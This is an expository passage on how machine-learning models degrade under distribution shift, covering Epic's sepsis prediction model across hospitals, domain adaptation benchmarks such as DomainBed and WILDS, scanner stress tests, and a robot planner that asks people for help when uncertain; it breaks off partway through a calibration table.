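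Reliance on orders explains only part of the drop. The record also contains less information early in a stay. Patients had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders at the first sign of treatment and 79 by the time they met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. That suggests that about 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop came from the harder task, and perhaps 0.06 from its use of clues from doctors. Before the criteria were met, the simple model performed nearly as well as Epic's.

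An antibiotic order is also a shortcut, but unlike the metal token on the chest X-rays, it is a real sign of infection at any hospital. However, it comes too late to be useful in an alarm. How late depends on how quickly the local doctors act, so the clue's value can change from one hospital to another even if the patients are the same.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found the same timing problem in two county emergency departments in Houston. Among patients with both sepsis and an alert, half of the alerts came after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was 0 minutes. Only 7.6% of all alerts preceded sepsis by six hours or less. The researchers think this was partly because the departments' mostly Hispanic and Black patients differed from those in Epic's original data, but they did not test this.

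### Alerts during the first wave of COVID-19

Patients can also change within one hospital while the software stays the same. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted version 1's alerts before and after the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases. Three weeks before, the hospitals together had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day, so about 9% of patients set off an alert. Three weeks after, they had 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts a day, or 21%.

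Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many healthier patients. But if the only change had been the loss of patients without alerts, the number of alerts would have stayed at 953 and the share would have risen only to 14%. The rest of the rise must come from patients who scored higher than those they replaced, or from higher scores among patients of the same kind.

The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. The researchers didn't check which patients had sepsis, so these counts can't be used to tell whether the model had become less accurate. Many of the new alerts may have been correct, since COVID-19 patients were often gravely ill. But even a correct alert could be a poor guide to treatment, because many hospitals had designed their response to alerts for bacterial infections.

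### Version 2, tuned at each site

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, which are small decision trees built in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. A hospital can fine-tune it by updating its parameters on records of the hospital's own past patients. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports that Epic also switched to Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires both a suspected infection and a specified worsening of organ function. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 health care organizations still used version 1.

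*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest independent test. It covers 227,091 encounters (visits or stays) in four health systems: the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. All four had fine-tuned the model. To compare them fairly, the researchers set each system's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 0.60. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom the model does not flag, and precision is the share of flagged patients who have sepsis.

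| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Version 1 ran in the background on the same patients and had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a precision of 7% to 14%. Version 2 did better on every measure at every site. But version 1 at its best site had a slightly higher AUROC than version 2 at Michigan, so the hospital could matter as much as the model version.

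The new version also seems to depend much less on doctors already suspecting sepsis. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUROC fell by at most 0.03. The new version did better at the two health systems where more sepsis cases began in the emergency department, and worse at the two large referral centres, where patients were more complex and sepsis often began later in the stay.

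The 60% figure excludes patients who met the sepsis criteria within the first hour and had no blood count yet, because version 2 gives no reliable score in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model caught 42% of all cases there in advance (60% of the remaining 70%).

### One patient, hundreds of scores

The table counts each encounter as one case and an alert at any time before sepsis as a success. At OHSU, a quarter of the successful first alerts came more than 81 hours before the patient met the sepsis criteria. An alert that early could justify closer observation, but the nurse who receives it will probably find nothing to treat yet.

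Precision is far lower for individual alerts, which are what clinicians see. The median Michigan patient received 93 scores. When a score above the threshold was counted as correct only if sepsis followed within four hours, precision was 2% to 4% at the four systems. Staff would have had to respond to 24 to 69 high scores for each correct one. With a 12-hour window, the range was 21 to 35.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, using 31,951 hospitalizations at Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals around Boston. The AUROC was 0.86 per hospitalization but 0.62 per prediction, and precision fell from 14.5% to 4%. They argue that evaluating per hospitalization overstates the model's performance. For a patient with sepsis, this method takes the highest score in the eight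 hours before onset and ignores earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis often go home within hours, so they have little time to trigger a false alarm.

Many hospitals mute the alarm for several hours after an alert so that staff don't see the same warning repeatedly. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the AUROC per prediction fell to 0.53. An early false alarm could silence a later correct one for the same patient. Muting also reduced the number of alerts at the four systems in the larger study, but precision stayed low.

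### The same alarm where sepsis is rarer

Precision depends heavily on how common sepsis is, even if the model detects it equally well everywhere. Suppose two hospitals, each with 10,000 patients, use an alarm with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.94. At the first, 350 patients (3.5%) have sepsis. The alarm flags 210 of them and 579 (6%) of the 9,650 others, so its precision is 210 out of 789, or about 27%.

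At the second hospital 1.8% have sepsis. The alarm flags 108 of the 180 cases and 589 of the 9,820 others, and precision is about 15%. The number of false alarms has hardly changed, but there are only half as many cases to find. In general, with sensitivity s, specificity c and a share p of patients with sepsis:

precision = s × p / (s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p))

The two shares are those of Emory and MetroHealth. MetroHealth's actual precision was 20% rather than 15% because its specificity was higher, at 0.96. To go from 15% to the first hospital's 27%, the second would need a specificity of about 0.97, which means halving its false alarm rate without missing more cases.

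This is also why AUROC can be a poor guide to workload. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC of the four systems, but a flagged patient was more likely to have sepsis at OHSU, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

### What local adjustment can repair

The easiest adjustment is for each hospital to set its own alarm threshold. A threshold of 37 caught 60% of the cases at Emory, but Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch the same share. The two models were tuned separately, so their scores aren't strictly on the same scale, which is one more reason not to copy a threshold from another hospital. But changing the threshold only trades missed cases against false alarms. If Michigan had raised its threshold, it would have had fewer false alarms but missed more than 40% of cases.

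Recalibration converts scores into probabilities that match the local rate of sepsis. If only that rate has changed, the correction multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor. Suppose that a patient has a 20% risk, or odds of 1 to 4, at the hospital where 3.5% of patients have sepsis. At the hospital with 1.8%, the overall odds of sepsis are about half as high, so this patient's odds fall to about 1 to 8, which is a risk of about 11%. A doctor can then weigh that risk against the harm of unnecessary antibiotics. However, the correction keeps patients in the same order, so it can't help where the model ranks a patient without sepsis above one who has it.

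Fine-tuning can change the order because the model can learn that a laboratory value or a combination of symptoms means something different among local patients. Fine-tuning requires past records with reliable sepsis labels and people able to do the work. It can't supply results from blood counts that haven't been taken yet, and a model tuned on last year's patients may still be wrong about next year's.

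It is unclear how much fine-tuning contributed to version 2's better results, because all four systems in the large test had tuned the model. Tufts used the untuned version and got an AUROC of 0.86 per hospitalization, in the middle of the tuned systems' range, so a good part of the improvement over version 1 may come from the new design and the new definition of sepsis. Tufts's per-prediction result of 0.62 was well below the tuned systems' 0.72 to 0.86, but the two teams calculated it differently.

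### Sepsis Watch goes from Duke to Ohio

A sepsis model can also keep its accuracy in a new place. Duke University has used Sepsis Watch, a recurrent neural network that processes measurements in sequence, since November 2018. Its training data came from patients at Duke's main hospital in 2014 and 2015. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 205,005 visits in 2020 and 2021 to four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community hospital group in Ohio, and reported an AUROC between 0.906 and 0.960. An earlier version of the study, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, gives the AUROC at Duke as 0.88 in the original test and 0.94 on later patients.

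Nobody ran the two models on the same patients, so these figures don't show that Sepsis Watch is better than Epic's model. The Sepsis Watch test covered only the first 36 hours of visits that began in an emergency department, the setting where Epic's second version also seems to do best. It used a sepsis definition that Duke had developed earlier, and Duke researchers were on the team, so it was less independent than the tests of Epic's model.

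Precision varied among the Ohio departments even though the AUROC was high in all of them. At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, precision was 24% and 23% at the two departments attached to hospitals, and 20% and 16% at the two standalone ones. The department with the lowest precision had the highest AUROC, 0.960. When Valan and colleagues instead fixed precision at 20%, the model caught 76% of cases at the largest department but only 27% at the one with the highest AUROC.

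They recommend choosing the threshold according to how many alerts the staff can handle, after a silent trial in which clinicians check the flagged patients. At the largest department, a low threshold would produce 147 alerts a day and catch nearly every case with about seven hours' warning, but only 2% of the alerts would be correct. A higher threshold would produce 29 alerts a day, 20% of them correct, and catch 84% of cases with about four hours' warning.

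### Alerts that change the data

Once a hospital acts on the alerts, its records no longer show what would have happened without them. This can make the alarm look either better or worse than it is. Suppose the alarm goes off for a patient whose kidneys are failing for a reason other than infection, and the doctor orders a culture and antibiotics to be safe. The usual way of applying Sepsis-3 to medical records counts those orders as a suspected infection, so the patient now meets the definition and the false alarm is recorded as correct.

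The opposite happens if an alert leads to early treatment that stops an infection before it damages any organs. That patient never meets the definition, so one of the alarm's most useful alerts looks like a false alarm. A model retrained on such records could learn to give similar patients lower scores. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, which recounts how Duke introduced Sepsis Watch, describes such feedback loops as an open problem for retraining.

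Doctors' orders can affect the scores as well as the labels. Ostermayer and colleagues point out that the alerts in Houston may have prompted them to order antibiotics and cultures, and that these orders may have influenced version 1's later scores.

Wong and colleagues looked for signs of this effect and found that the rate of sepsis didn't change noticeably after version 2 went live. This is only partly reassuring, because all four systems had already been using version 1's alerts, so any effect on the labels would have been present in the earlier records too. The comparison between the versions may also have favoured version 2, since only its alerts reached staff during the study and could influence their orders.

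A hospital can avoid the distortion by running a new model with its scores hidden from clinicians, as Tufts did. The four health systems in the larger study couldn't hide both versions at once because their staff already relied on the alerts.

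## Domain adaptation tested on image collections from new places

Collections of photographs differ so consistently that a program can often identify which one a picture came from. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, trained a simple classifier on 1,000 photographs from each of twelve collections used in object recognition research. It identified the right collection for 39% of new photographs, against 8% for random guessing. Even when every picture was a cropped image of a car, from one of five collections, it got 61% right, against 20% for random guessing. One collection mostly showed cars from the side, and another had many racing cars.

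Programs trained on one collection did much worse on the others. Torralba and Efros measured this with average precision, which is high when a program ranks photographs that contain a car above those that don't. Across six collections, average precision fell from a mean of 53.4% on the program's own collection to 27.5% on the other five. But a program trained to find people in ImageNet scored 20.7% there and 33.9% on the other collections, mainly because two of them were very easy. A change in the score can therefore reflect how hard the new pictures are as well as how unfamiliar they are.

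Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the guessing experiment with modern networks and three much larger collections: YFCC, which comes from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and CC and DataComp, which come from the wider web. A network trained on a million images from each collection identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% by chance. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse as many labelled examples as they liked, averaged 45.4%. When three random samples of YFCC replaced the collections, the network's accuracy on new images fell to chance, so its earlier success depended on real differences between the collections.

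Those differences may have little to do with what the pictures show. In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) attribute much of the accuracy to traces of each image's original size, which remain after the images are all resized to the same dimensions. They gave three networks trained on this task 1,000 meaningless computer-generated textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp. The networks assigned 75% to 83% of the textures to DataComp. When they sorted the real images into three groups by content, without using the collection labels, the groups matched the collections only 47% of the time.

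That 47% probably understates the differences in content, since a program that sorts images by content may well group them by subject, such as dogs or beaches, before it separates Flickr images from other web images. A simple classifier that used the same features but was given the collection labels reached 67%. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) also reports that YFCC has more outdoor scenes and people, while CC and DataComp have more advertisements and other graphics.

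Domain adaptation methods adjust a model trained on one source of data, or domain, to work on another. Many need only unlabelled data from the new domain, whereas the hospitals that fine-tuned their sepsis model needed labelled records of their own patients. Methods that need no new labels would be very useful for wildlife cameras, for example, because a camera at a new site can take thousands of photographs before anybody has labelled one.

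### Weighting the old examples

Suppose a program that looks for animals in photographs is wrong about 5% of day photographs and 30% of night photographs. If 80% of the training photographs were taken during the day, its average error on them is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%. At a new site where 60% of the photographs were taken at night, the same program's average error is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 30% = 20%.

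Importance weighting can recover the second figure from the old photographs. Each gets a weight equal to the frequency of its kind at the new site divided by the frequency in training, which is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 for day and 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 for night. The weighted error on the old photographs is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 5% + 0.2 × 3 × 30% = 20%, as at the new site. In general, if p(x) is the probability of an input x in training and q(x) its probability in use, the average loss in use is

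Σ q(x) × loss(x) = Σ p(x) × [q(x) / p(x)] × loss(x)

because p(x) cancels. Training on the weighted loss makes a mistake at night count six times as much as a mistake by day.

A dataset classifier can estimate the weights for real photographs, which don't fall into two distinct groups. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of old and new photographs and gives a photograph a probability c of being new, the weight is c / (1 − c). In the example, a mixture of 100 old and 100 new photographs contains 20 old and 60 new night photographs. A night photograph therefore has a 0.75 probability of being new, which gives a weight of 3, as before.

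The identity holds only if every kind of input at the new site also occurs in training. If the old cameras never worked at night, p(x) is zero for night photographs, and no weight can replace the missing pictures. Having only a few night photographs is also a problem. If 10 of 1,000 training photographs were taken at night, each gets a weight of 60, and those 10 carry 60% of the total weight. A dataset classifier that is nearly always right is a bad sign, because almost all the old photographs then get weights close to zero. The method also assumes covariate shift, so it can't help if the right answer for a given photograph has changed.

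### Features that hide where an image came from

Domain-adversarial training, which Ganin and colleagues described in 2016, also uses a dataset classifier, but trains the rest of the network to make that classifier fail. It has three parts:

1. A feature extractor turns each image into a list of numbers, its features.
2. A label classifier uses the features to predict the answer, such as the species. It trains on the labelled images from the old domain (the source).
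3. A domain classifier uses the same features to predict whether the image comes from the source or from the new domain (the target). This requires no species labels.

Training improves both classifiers, but it also adjusts the feature extractor to produce features that help the label classifier and hinder the domain classifier. If this works, the domain classifier does no better than chance. The hope is that the label classifier will then work as well on target images as on source images, since their features look just like those it trained on.

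CORAL (correlation alignment), a simpler method with the same aim, penalises differences between domains in the features' averages and in how the features vary together. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) instead looks for features on which the same simple classifier is best in every training domain.

Much of the theory behind alignment comes from a bound that Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010. For any classifier of a chosen type,

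target error ≤ source error + ½ d + λ

The source error is easy to measure with labelled source images. The divergence d measures how much the two domains differ for classifiers of this type. Two such classifiers may disagree with each other more often in one domain than in the other, and ½ d is the largest difference in disagreement rates that any pair can produce. Estimating d requires only unlabelled images. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error, source plus target, that any single classifier of this type can achieve. Measuring λ requires target labels, which domain adaptation tries to do without.

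Aligning the features reduces d but can increase λ. Suppose half of the photographs from the old cameras contain an animal, only a tenth of those from the new cameras do, and the features record exactly whether an animal is there. A classifier trained on the old photographs makes no mistakes in either place. But the domain classifier can still do better than chance, because a photograph with an animal is more likely to be an old one. To remove this clue completely, training has to make the features of an animal equally common in both places. If half of the old photographs keep these features, 40% of the new photographs must get them despite being empty, which raises the error at the new site from 0 to 40%.

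Alignment leaves the bound at 40%, because ½ d falls from 0.4 to 0 while λ rises from 0 to 0.4. An engineer without labels from the new site would see d fall to zero while the error on the old photographs stayed at zero, and could easily conclude that the adaptation had worked perfectly.

### Groups, guessed labels and confident answers

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) uses training examples labelled by group, such as the camera or hospital they came from. During training, it gives increasing weight to the groups with the largest errors, to reduce the error of the worst group instead of the average error. This protects against a change in the mix of familiar groups, but it doesn't give the same protection for a hospital that was not in the training data.

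In self-training, a model labels the new images and then trains on those labels. A version called Noisy Student first trains a "teacher" network on the labelled data, uses it to label the new images, then trains a "student" on heavily altered copies of them. FixMatch is similar but updates the labels continually from the start of training. Both methods risk training the model on its own mistakes in the new domain.

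Tent (2021) adapts a model during use, without labels or the original training data. It measures the uncertainty of each prediction by its entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p runs over the probabilities of the possible answers. A prediction of 60% "deer" and 40% "empty" has an entropy of 0.97 bits, while one of 95% and 5% has 0.29 bits. For each batch of new images, Tent adjusts a small set of numbers that rescale and shift the network's internal signals, to lower the average entropy of its predictions. This helps if the model is mostly right but less sure than before. However, confident mistakes also have low entropy, and a model that called every photograph empty with complete certainty would have the lowest entropy possible.

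### DomainBed: nine methods with equal tuning

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine methods in a test suite called DomainBed, using the same networks, data and tuning effort for each. The task was domain generalisation, which is stricter than adaptation because the methods get no data from the test domain. One method was plain training, which minimises the average error over all the training examples regardless of where they came from. The others included group DRO, domain-adversarial training, CORAL and IRM.

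The domains came from seven image collections. One collection, for example, had photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, and another had wildlife photographs from different sites. The researchers held out each domain in turn for testing. They tried 20 random settings of each method per test domain and ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

They also compared three ways of choosing among the 20 settings, because a method that is supposed to work without data from the test domain can't use such data for tuning either. These are the average accuracies on the test domains:

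| Data used to choose the settings | Plain training | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training domains | 67.0% | 67.2% (CORAL) |
| Each training domain left out in turn | 63.8% | 64.7% (MMD, another alignment method) |
| Images from the test domain itself | 68.9% | 69.4% (MMD) |

No method beat plain training by as much as one percentage point on average, however the researchers chose the settings. Their plain training also beat the best published results for specialised methods on four of the collections, scoring 67.5% against 65.5% on one collection of household and office objects. They attribute this to a larger network, careful tuning and strong data augmentation (training on randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured copies of the images).

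The one large exception was Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour correlates with the correct answer, but the strength and direction of the correlation depend on the domain. IRM reached 70.2% there, against 58.5% for plain training, but only when the settings were chosen using labelled images from the test domain. When they were chosen using held-out images from the training domains, IRM got 51.8% and plain training 52.0%.

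### WILDS: new cameras and new hospitals

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets with shifts that users actually face, because few people need a program that learns from photographs to recognise cartoons. One has 203,029 photographs from 323 wildlife cameras, with different cameras for training and testing. Another has small image patches from microscope slides of lymph nodes, and the task is to spot tumour tissue in slides from a hospital not in the training data.

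Models with plain training did much worse in the new places. Tumour detection was right 93.2% of the time on slides from familiar hospitals and 70.3% of the time on slides from the new one. For the wildlife cameras, the researchers used macro F1, which accounts for missed animals and false identifications in each species and weights rare and common species equally. The score fell from 47.0 at familiar sites to 31.0 at new ones.

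Koh and colleagues addressed a problem that also affects the older ImageNet result, which is that accuracy may drop because the new images are harder rather than because they are unfamiliar. Heads of wheat, for example, are harder to count where they grow close together. Where the researchers had enough data, they compared a model trained partly on data from the new domain with one trained without it, using the same test images for both. Even with this control, accuracy on wheat images was 63.3% with training data from the new regions and 49.6% without. These losses are little evidence of how common the problem is, because the researchers chose datasets with large drops. They left out several others where the loss was modest, such as some shifts in restaurant and product reviews.

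CORAL, IRM and group DRO mostly failed to help. At the new hospital they scored 59.5%, 64.2% and 68.4%, all below plain training, although results varied by six to eight points between training runs. At the new camera sites, CORAL scored 32.8, slightly better than plain training, while IRM fell to 15.1.

Group DRO did help with recognising abusive online comments. It raised the score, which was accuracy for the worst-served demographic group, from 56.0% to 70.0%. The method is meant for cases like this, where all the groups appear in the training data and only their shares matter. CORAL and IRM also improved the score, but Koh and colleagues explain that this was because their implementations showed the model more examples from the minority groups.

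### Adding 14.5 million unlabelled examples

CORAL may have done poorly because its inventors designed it to adapt using unlabelled data from the target, which WILDS had not supplied. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the ten datasets and tested a wider range of methods. The table shows three image tasks. The third is to identify land use in satellite images taken later than the training images, scored by accuracy in the region of the world where it is lowest.

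| Training | New camera sites (macro F1) | New hospital (accuracy) | Later satellite images (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, without augmentation | 30.6 | 70.8% | 33.7% |
| Plain, with augmentation | 32.2 | 82.0% | 34.8% |
| CORAL | 27.9 | 77.9% | 34.1% |
| Domain-adversarial training | 31.9 | 68.4% | 34.6% |
| FixMatch | 31.0 | 71.0% | 32.1% |
| Noisy Student | 32.1 | 86.7% | 37.8% |
| SwAV pre-training | 29.0 | 91.4% | 36.3% |
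| Plain, with true labels for the extra images | 44.0 | not tested | 58.7% |

Augmentation alone raised accuracy at the new hospital by 11 points. It included random colour changes, which resemble a real difference between hospitals, because hospitals stain their slides in slightly different shades. SwAV added another 9 points. It first trains a network on the unlabelled slides to treat altered copies of the same image alike, then fine-tunes it on the labelled slides from the old hospitals. Its accuracy of 91.4% is close to what plain training achieved on familiar hospitals, which shows that the new hospital's slides were not much harder in themselves.

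None of the adaptation methods beat plain training at the new camera sites. The unlabelled photographs came from 3,215 cameras at other sites, so the methods could not adapt to the test sites themselves. But training with labels for those same photographs raised the score from 32.2 to 44.0, so the photographs contained useful information that the methods failed to extract. In the satellite task, true labels raised the score by 24 points, while the best method using unlabelled images raised it by 3.

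The five tasks outside image classification involved poverty estimates, wheat, molecules and two kinds of text, and the extra data brought no clear gain in any of them. Noisy Student and SwAV depend on altered copies of examples that have the same correct answer as the originals. Such copies are easy to make from a photograph, but changing a few atoms in a molecule or a few words in a review can change the answer.

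### Were the tests at fault?

To check whether they had implemented the methods badly, Sagawa and colleagues ran them on a standard test of adapting from photographs to sketches, and all except CORAL beat plain training. Success on that older kind of test evidently doesn't carry over to images from new cameras and hospitals, which supports the complaint that researchers had been developing methods on the wrong data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz raise the same doubt about some of their own collections, and point out that anyone who needed to classify cartoons could label a few.

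It is harder to judge whether the tuning was at fault. Adaptation methods have more settings than plain training, so 20 random tries cover a smaller share of the possible combinations. But DomainBed's results with tuning on the test domain suggest that better tuning alone would not change the ranking much. Tuning on the test domain raised accuracy by about two points for plain training too, and the best rival's lead was still only half a point. The two teams also disagree on which data to tune with. In DomainBed, held-out data from the training domains worked better than leaving one domain out, while Koh and colleagues found that a separate validation domain, such as another hospital, worked as well or better. WILDS generally has many more domains that resemble each other, so one new hospital or camera is a better guide to the next than sketches are to photographs.

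Averaging results over many datasets can also hide how well a method handles one kind of shift. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that each method makes a different, untestable assumption about what stays the same. IRM succeeded with coloured digits, and group DRO with online comments, where the shift matched the method's assumption. Choosing a method this way is difficult in practice because someone has to know in advance what will change. The colour changes that helped at the new hospital required knowing only that stains differ, and they were also among the least demanding remedies in the comparison.

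### Models with unknown training data

Most current systems start from a large model that somebody else has trained on web data. This often helps, but it didn't remove the performance losses in WILDS, where many networks already started from models pre-trained on ImageNet or large amounts of text. SwAV's success at the new hospital came from pre-training on images from that hospital.

Large pretrained models also make it harder to define a shift. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, point out that developers often don't disclose the training data, so outsiders can't compare it with the data in use. Without a sample of the training data, an engineer can't calculate importance weights or train a domain classifier. Methods such as Tent don't have this problem because they need only the model and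 the new inputs. Wang and colleagues consider them effective for mild shifts, but no adjustment based on unlabelled inputs can supply a fact the model never learned.

They propose systems that first work out how an input is unfamiliar, then choose a response, such as adapting the model, looking something up, using a calculator or passing the case to a person. They argue formally that a model with access to outside resources can handle everything it could handle before and possibly more, but admit that this is true by definition. The argument doesn't show that a system can reliably tell which response an input needs, and the proposal depends on that ability.

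### Brightness tests and simulated scanners

Before a hospital uses a model with a new scanner, it would like to know how much the model's performance will drop. Stress tests usually alter existing images in simple ways. *Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification* (2023) changes the brightness, contrast, sharpness and blur of X-rays and skin photographs, and *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) still uses contrast changes to imitate differences between scanners.

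Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, checked such tests against real changes of scanner. They trained 18 networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, nine on images from Philips scanners and nine on images from another make, IDC, then tested each network on the make it hadn't seen. They matched the two sets of images on patients' ages and the share with pneumonia so that these would not distort the comparison. They also trained nine networks to judge breast density in mammograms from one scanner model and tested them on three others.

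As an alternative to the simple tests, they built a generative model that redraws an X-ray as if another scanner had taken it. The model separates the features specific to the patient's image from those that depend on the scanner, replaces the scanner features with another scanner's, and produces a new picture of roughly the same chest. The table shows the average difference, in percentage points, between each test's predicted change in performance and the real change. Performance is measured by average precision for the X-rays and AUROC for the mammograms.

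| New scanner | Brightness test | Best of five simple tests | Redrawn images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philips (X-ray) | 4.5 | 4.1 | 1.7 |
| IDC (X-ray) | 8.6 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Senograph 2000D (mammogram) | 3.7 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Lorad Selenia (mammogram) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Clearview CSm (mammogram) | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

On Philips scanners, performance dropped substantially more than the simple tests predicted. The simple tests also made the mammogram networks look more robust than they were, probably because training had already included the same kinds of changes to brightness, contrast and blur. On IDC scanners, however, the networks did better than on the make used in training, and the simple tests failed to predict the improvement.

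The redrawn images were clearly better for two of the five scanners and about as good as the best simple test for the other three. This comparison favors the simple tests, because a hospital wouldn't know beforehand which one to trust. The redrawn images also correctly predicted whether performance would rise or fall for every X-ray scanner change and in 96% of the mammogram cases.

The redrawn images may be less useful for choosing between models. For the X-ray scanners, Stammel and colleagues report a correlation of 0.93 between predicted and real changes, against 0.30 for the best simple test. But Kendall's τ, the share of pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked incorrectly, was only 0.49. A test that correctly separated the nine networks that faced a loss from the nine that faced a gain, but ordered the networks within each group at random, would average about 0.53. So these results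 give no evidence that the redrawn images can identify the better of two networks for the same new scanner. τ was 0.70 for a change in the patients' recorded sex and 0.83 for that change combined with a change of scanner, both too high to be explained this way.

The generative model had also been trained on images from the new scanners, though without diagnoses. A hospital could use this method before its doctors have labelled any images from a new machine, but it would first need a good number of those images.

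## A kitchen robot that asks for help when it is unsure

A system that can't adapt to every new situation can still pass difficult cases to a person, if it can recognize them. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) built KnowNo, a program that does this for robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. They tested it on a mobile robot with an arm in an office kitchen.

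The robot stood at a counter beside bins for recycling, compost and landfill, and many of its instructions were deliberately ambiguous. One was to put the bowl in the microwave when there was a plastic bowl and a metal bowl, and only the plastic one was safe to heat. In another, a user mentioned an apple and a bottle of water, said "it is rotten" and asked the robot to dispose of it.

KnowNo handles an instruction as follows:

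1. A language model receives the instruction and a text description of the scene, and proposes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The program adds option E, which stands for anything not on the list.
2. The same model then gets a multiple-choice question about which option is right. Its probabilities for the five letters serve as its confidence in the options.
3. The program keeps every option whose confidence reaches a threshold that the engineers set in advance.
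4. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose among the remaining options, and the person stops the robot if none of them is right.

The multiple-choice format makes the options comparable because the letters that label them are all equally short. The probability that a language model assigns to a whole sentence depends heavily on the sentence's length. A software agent deciding where to click on a screen has no such short list of options.

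Ren and colleagues set a target of 85% and compared KnowNo with a robot that never asked for help and with a simpler rule. The simpler rule adds options in order of confidence until their combined confidence passes a chosen level. The team chose the level so that the rule was right as often as KnowNo in simulation.

| | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
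| Simpler rule | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

The target applies to the plan, and KnowNo met it. The robot then failed to carry out some of the right plans, so it completed only 76% of the tasks. It also asked for help often, 67 times in every 100 scenarios. These requests raised the number of right plans from 62 to 87, so roughly 25 of them prevented a mistake. An ordinary kitchen presumably has fewer ambiguous instructions, so the robot would need to ask less often.

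With a weaker language model, the robot asks more questions but doesn't make more mistakes. GPT-3.5 was strongly biased toward options D and E over A and B. In a test without the physical robot, KnowNo still got 87% of the plans right with this model, but it asked for help in 86% of the scenarios.

### Noise in the task and ignorance of it

Someone who asks a robot to put a yellow block next to a green bowl may want it on a particular side without specifying which. More training data of the same kind would not reveal the intended side. Researchers call such noise in the task aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance that more data could reduce, such as ignorance about a utensil that never appeared in training.

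Asking a person can resolve both, but raw confidence is a poor guide to whether an input is unfamiliar. A classifier's probabilities add up to 1 even for an input unlike anything in its training data, and ordinary training doesn't require them to be spread evenly for such inputs.

An ensemble makes gaps in what a model has learned easier to detect. Engineers train several networks on the same data from different random starting points, then average their probabilities. If ten networks each give a picture a 50% chance of showing a cat and a 50% chance of showing a dog, their agreement suggests that the picture is unclear. If five instead give "cat" 95% and the other five give "dog" 95%, the average is still 50%. Each network alone would report 95% for its answer, but the disagreement between them suggests that the training data didn't determine which answer is right.

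Ren and colleagues also tried a kind of ensemble with a single language model. They gave it the same question 20 times with different examples in the prompt and counted how often it gave each answer. This often worked well, but it took 20 times as much computing. In some scenarios the right option never came up in 20 tries, so its estimated probability was zero.

### Confidence on corrupted images

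In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) measured how reliable such estimates remain as inputs move away from the training data. They trained image classifiers on ordinary photographs and tested them on copies altered by one of 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five strengths.

Their measure is expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. An error of 0.2 means an average gap of 20 percentage points.

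Calibration got worse with stronger corruption for every method. The table gives the error over all 80 combinations of corruption type and strength, for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs in ten categories. The upper quartile is the error that a quarter of the combinations exceeded.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
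|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
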